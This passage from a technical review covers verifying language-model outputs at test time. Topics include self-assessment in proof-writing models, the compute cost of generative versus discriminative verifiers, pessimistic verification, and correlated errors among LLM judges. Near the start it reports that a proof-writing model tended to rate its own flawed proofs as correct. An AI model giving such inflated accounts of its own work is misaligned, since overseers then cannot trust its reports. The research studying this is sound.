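DeepSeek found the same gap between solving and self-assessment at much larger scale. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with a separate model grading them. When asked to assess its own work, the proof writer tended to call proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They then based 24% of the reward on self-assessment and 76% on the quality of the proof. The final model both wrote and checked proofs, and with heavy test-time compute it scored 118 out of 120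 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues didn't compare it with a proof writer trained without self-assessment, so it's unclear how much joint training contributed to the score.

DeepSeek later applied the arrangement more widely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes training one network with reinforcement learning both to do tasks that are hard to check by program and to judge the results. Joint training is evidently practical at that size, but DeepSeek's use of it is weak evidence that either skill improves the other.

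Software repair offers a more direct test of whether solving practice helps verification. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs and to write tests that distinguish good fixes from bad ones. They measured its judgement on a fixed set of repairs, so an improving solver couldn't make the task easier. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both skills raised the share of wrong repairs the model rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%, and the model also accepted more of the correct ones. Rewarding only correct repairs gave about a third of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on examples of tests that separate buggy code from fixed code. The result therefore fits the idea that solving practice helps a model that has already learned to verify. Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to this than to training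 on solutions alone.

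## What extra verification costs and where it stops helping, 2025 to 2026

GenRM needed fewer solutions than a discriminative verifier to reach a given accuracy, but it wrote 32 rationales for each solution. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (April 2025), Singhi, Bansal and colleagues objected that comparing verifiers at the same number of solutions leaves out the compute needed to generate these rationales. Two of them, Hritik Bansal and Arian Hosseini, had also co-written the GenRM paper.

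### The price of a rationale

A language model with P parameters does about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes, so the cost of a text grows with its length. Singhi and colleagues count in units of one solution. Let t be the number of tokens in a rationale divided by the number in a solution. If models of the same size write both, N solutions with K rationales each cost

N(1 + tK).

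Self-consistency writes no rationales, so it costs N.

On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's result with five solutions instead of 32, or 6.4 times fewer, but it also wrote 32 rationales for each solution. If a rationale takes as much computation to write as a solution, and writing one solution counts as one unit, GenRM-CoT took 5 × 33 = 165 units. The discriminative verifier took 32 units, plus one scoring pass per solution. Counting only the text written, GenRM-CoT used about five times as much computation.

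This calculation assumes that the solver and verifier are the same size. In GenRM's mathematics tests, Gemma verifiers with at most 9 billion parameters checked solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose size Google has not published. With t still at 1, the two methods would use the same amount of compute if the verifier were about a sixth of the solver's size.

To compare generative verification directly with self-consistency, Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a verifier on rationales that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct solution. These rationales tended to be longer than the solutions, so the team set t at 2. Counting only the solutions generated, the verifier with 32 rationales per solution matched self-consistency using a quarter as many. When both methods used the same total computation, self-consistency did better until that total was large. The table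 shows how much more computation generative verification needed than self-consistency, both to match it and to reach the stated gain.

| Model | Verifier | Test | Compute to match | Gain | Compute for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost 100% | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
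| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The MATH test had only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems. But the same pattern appeared with every model, including QwQ-32B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. Generative verification did better than self-consistency at large budgets because self-consistency had stopped improving, at around 128 solutions for the small Llama model on MATH. The relative gains were largest, up to 30%, on the hardest MATH problems, where self-consistency is weakest.

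Better verifiers need less computation to reach a given accuracy. The fine-tuned Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less than the same model with only a prompt. The multiples in the table therefore apply to particular verifiers and could shrink as verifiers improve.

The team also asked how to divide a compute budget, C, between the number of solutions, N, and the number of rationales per solution, K. They tried up to 128 of each with the fine-tuned Llama verifier and found that the best N grew as C^0.57 and the best K as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each. More solutions raise the chance that at least one is correct, and more rationales help the verifier recognise it.

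The rule doesn't fit every setting. Iyengar adapted it to a pool of prompted judges and compared its choices with the best allocation in hindsight. The adapted rule fell short of that allocation by only 0.05 percentage points on the 500-problem MATH set, but by 1.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### A cheap score against a written check

Discriminative verification is another low-compute alternative, alongside self-consistency. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared discriminative and generative verifiers on equal compute budgets in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (October 2025). A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, while the generative one, Heimdall, had 32 billion.

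On one high-end graphics processor, generating 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds. Scoring them with the discriminative verifier took 1.7 seconds, while checking each one twice with Heimdall took 3,424 seconds.

On its own, the discriminative verifier selected answers poorly. Best-of-32 scored 60.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency, and also did worse on two of the other three tests. The team therefore combined the verifier's scores with votes. For each distinct answer, they averaged the scores of the n solutions that gave it and subtracted 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1). This penalises rare answers, so one wrong solution with a very high score is less likely to be selected. The combination scored 69.1%.

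Heimdall checked each solution twice, and its scores were combined in a similar way. The discriminative method still beat it by 15.3% when each had 13.8 minutes per problem, and by 2.8% at 15.7 minutes. On two budgets measured in arithmetic operations instead of time, the discriminative method led by 6.1% and 2.5%. Above about 22.5 minutes per problem, Heimdall, the generative verifier, did better.

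The team's timings explain much of the early gap. In 13.8 minutes, the generative method could write and check only about two solutions, while the discriminative method could write and score about 16. In 15.7 minutes, the generative method could write and check four, and most of the gap disappeared.

Montgomery and colleagues show that when compute is limited, a small scorer combined with voting works better than a large verifier that writes long checks. But the large verifier was also about twenty times the size of the scorer, a difference GenRM's comparisons didn't have, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of writing a rationale.

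### Proofs, where there is no vote

These compute comparisons depend on voting, which doesn't work for proofs, essays and other long answers. A developer who samples many such answers needs a way to judge them, even if it takes a lot of compute.

Shao and colleagues had DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's proof-writing model, write 64 proofs for each of the hardest problems and check each proof 64 times. Each check lists any flaws and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that report flaws. The model then writes a new proof from each proof-check pair. The process repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

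The search ranks proofs by their average score across the checks, which is close to GenRM's rule, and stops only when the checks are unanimous. Each problem takes 64 proofs and 4,096 checks before any revision.

With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to expert graders. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own attempts. So a system can use repeated checks to solve hard problems without voting on answers. But because the search combined sampling, checking and revision, the result doesn't show how much more 64 checks helped than eight would have.

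In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) varied the number of checks per proof and chose among existing proofs by average score. Selection improved up to 32 checks, then levelled off.

They also found a procedure that needs less computation for large sets. Their model compares proofs in pairs, in a knockout tournament that reduces 256 proofs to 16, and then checks each survivor 32 times. This takes 240 comparisons and 512 checks, while checking all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 checks. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the procedure chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler tournament without repeated checks never did.

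Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs for two harder problems from the same competition. A much weaker model had written the proofs, and all of them had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

### Mistakes that most checks repeat

Extra checks don't correct a mistake that a verifier makes every time, and a majority vote can make a frequent mistake even more frequent. If each check finds a subtle flaw in a proof 30% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent checks will reject the proof only about 10% of the time, because most of the checks usually miss the flaw.

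Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any check reports an error. In the same example, this catches the flaw 96% of the time, but it also rejects more sound proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time, nine checks will reject 17% of sound proofs.

On 300 graded proofs for IMO-level problems, adding checks barely changed the verifier's performance under majority voting but kept improving it under the stricter rule. The team's best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the score from 0.780 to 0.849 on a measure that balances performance on sound and flawed proofs, but the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

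Some of that fall comes from errors by the human graders. When the team read 20 proofs that the graders had passed but GPT-5-mini had rejected, they found critical errors in ten and only four baseless rejections. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless, so the stricter rule depends on a verifier that rarely reports flaws that aren't there.

Iyengar, in October 2026, worked out when majority verdicts lower the ceiling that an imperfect verifier puts on accuracy. That ceiling is the system's precision, the share of correct solutions among those accepted. The system again submits an accepted solution at random, but now accepts a solution only if most of k checks do, where k is odd. Let T_k be the share of correct solutions that pass this vote and F_k the share of wrong ones. Using k checks instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when

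F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, replacing a single check with a majority vote over very many checks lowers precision from 0.561 to 0.500. In this example, 40% of solutions are correct, and every check accepts the same 90% of them, so adding checks doesn't change that rate. Of the wrong solutions, 60% are misleading. A check accepts a misleading solution 75% of the time and any other wrong solution 5% of the time, so one check accepts 47% of wrong solutions overall. The majority vote accepts 60% of them, because it accepts every misleading solution and none of the others.

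GenRM instead submits the solution with the highest average score. Iyengar doesn't apply this rule to the example, but if each "Yes" counts as 1 and each "No" as 0, most correct solutions average 1 and the misleading wrong ones average about 0.75. With 32 checks, a misleading solution has a 0.01% chance of a perfect score. About 99% of the time, a set of ten solutions includes at least one correct solution that is always accepted, so GenRM's rule would almost always choose correctly.

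Averaging fails when a wrong solution has a higher mean score than every correct one. This can happen in Iyengar's second example, where the wrong solutions are the same as before but a check accepts each correct solution only 60% of the time. Majority voting helps here, because with enough checks it accepts every correct solution, and precision rises from 0.460 to 0.526. But GenRM's rule would rank the misleading solutions, at 0.75, above the correct ones, at 0.6. Sampling more rationales would make this error more certain, and so would sampling more solutions, because a misleading one is then more likely to be present.

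Iyengar also measured the effect of voting on real solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each check went to one of eight LLM judges at random, so the votes mixed different models' errors. On MATH, a third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one check to nine raised the acceptance of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong solutions rose proportionally more, which narrowly met the condition for harm. Final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

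On GPQA, nine checks cut acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Accuracy improved by 1.2 points with four solutions per problem, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Iyengar tried choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. This reached 86% to 93% on MATH, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts, but only about 43% on GPQA, where a single judge's verdict gave 46% to 49%. Weaver's score isn't a plain average of repeated checks, so this is indirect evidence about GenRM. Still, it shows that the better rule can change from one test to another, so a developer needs some problems with known answers to find out which to use.

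### Asking different models

If one verifier repeats its mistakes, a different verifier may not share them. In *VStress*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about correctness an extra call adds beyond earlier verdicts. Another call to the same model added 0.0126 on their scale, a call to a variant from the same family added 0.0462, and a call to a model from another family added 0.0913, about seven times as much as the same model.

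Hu and colleagues also simulated five verdicts, each wrong about 36% of the time. When the errors were independent, majority voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and incorrect items) from 64.2% to 75.2%. As the team increased how often verdicts were copied from one another, the gain shrank steadily and reached zero when all five were always the same.

Models from different companies still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, n judges carry as much information as

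n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set, the majority vote scored 77.7% and the best single judge 84.2%. People often disagree about these items, so the figures may not carry over to mathematics. But Kohli found that the judges were equivalent to a similar number of independent judges, 2.0, when they chose between pairs of responses from a reward-model benchmark. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In Kohli's tests, asking the judges to reason step by step did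 not eliminate the correlation between their errors.
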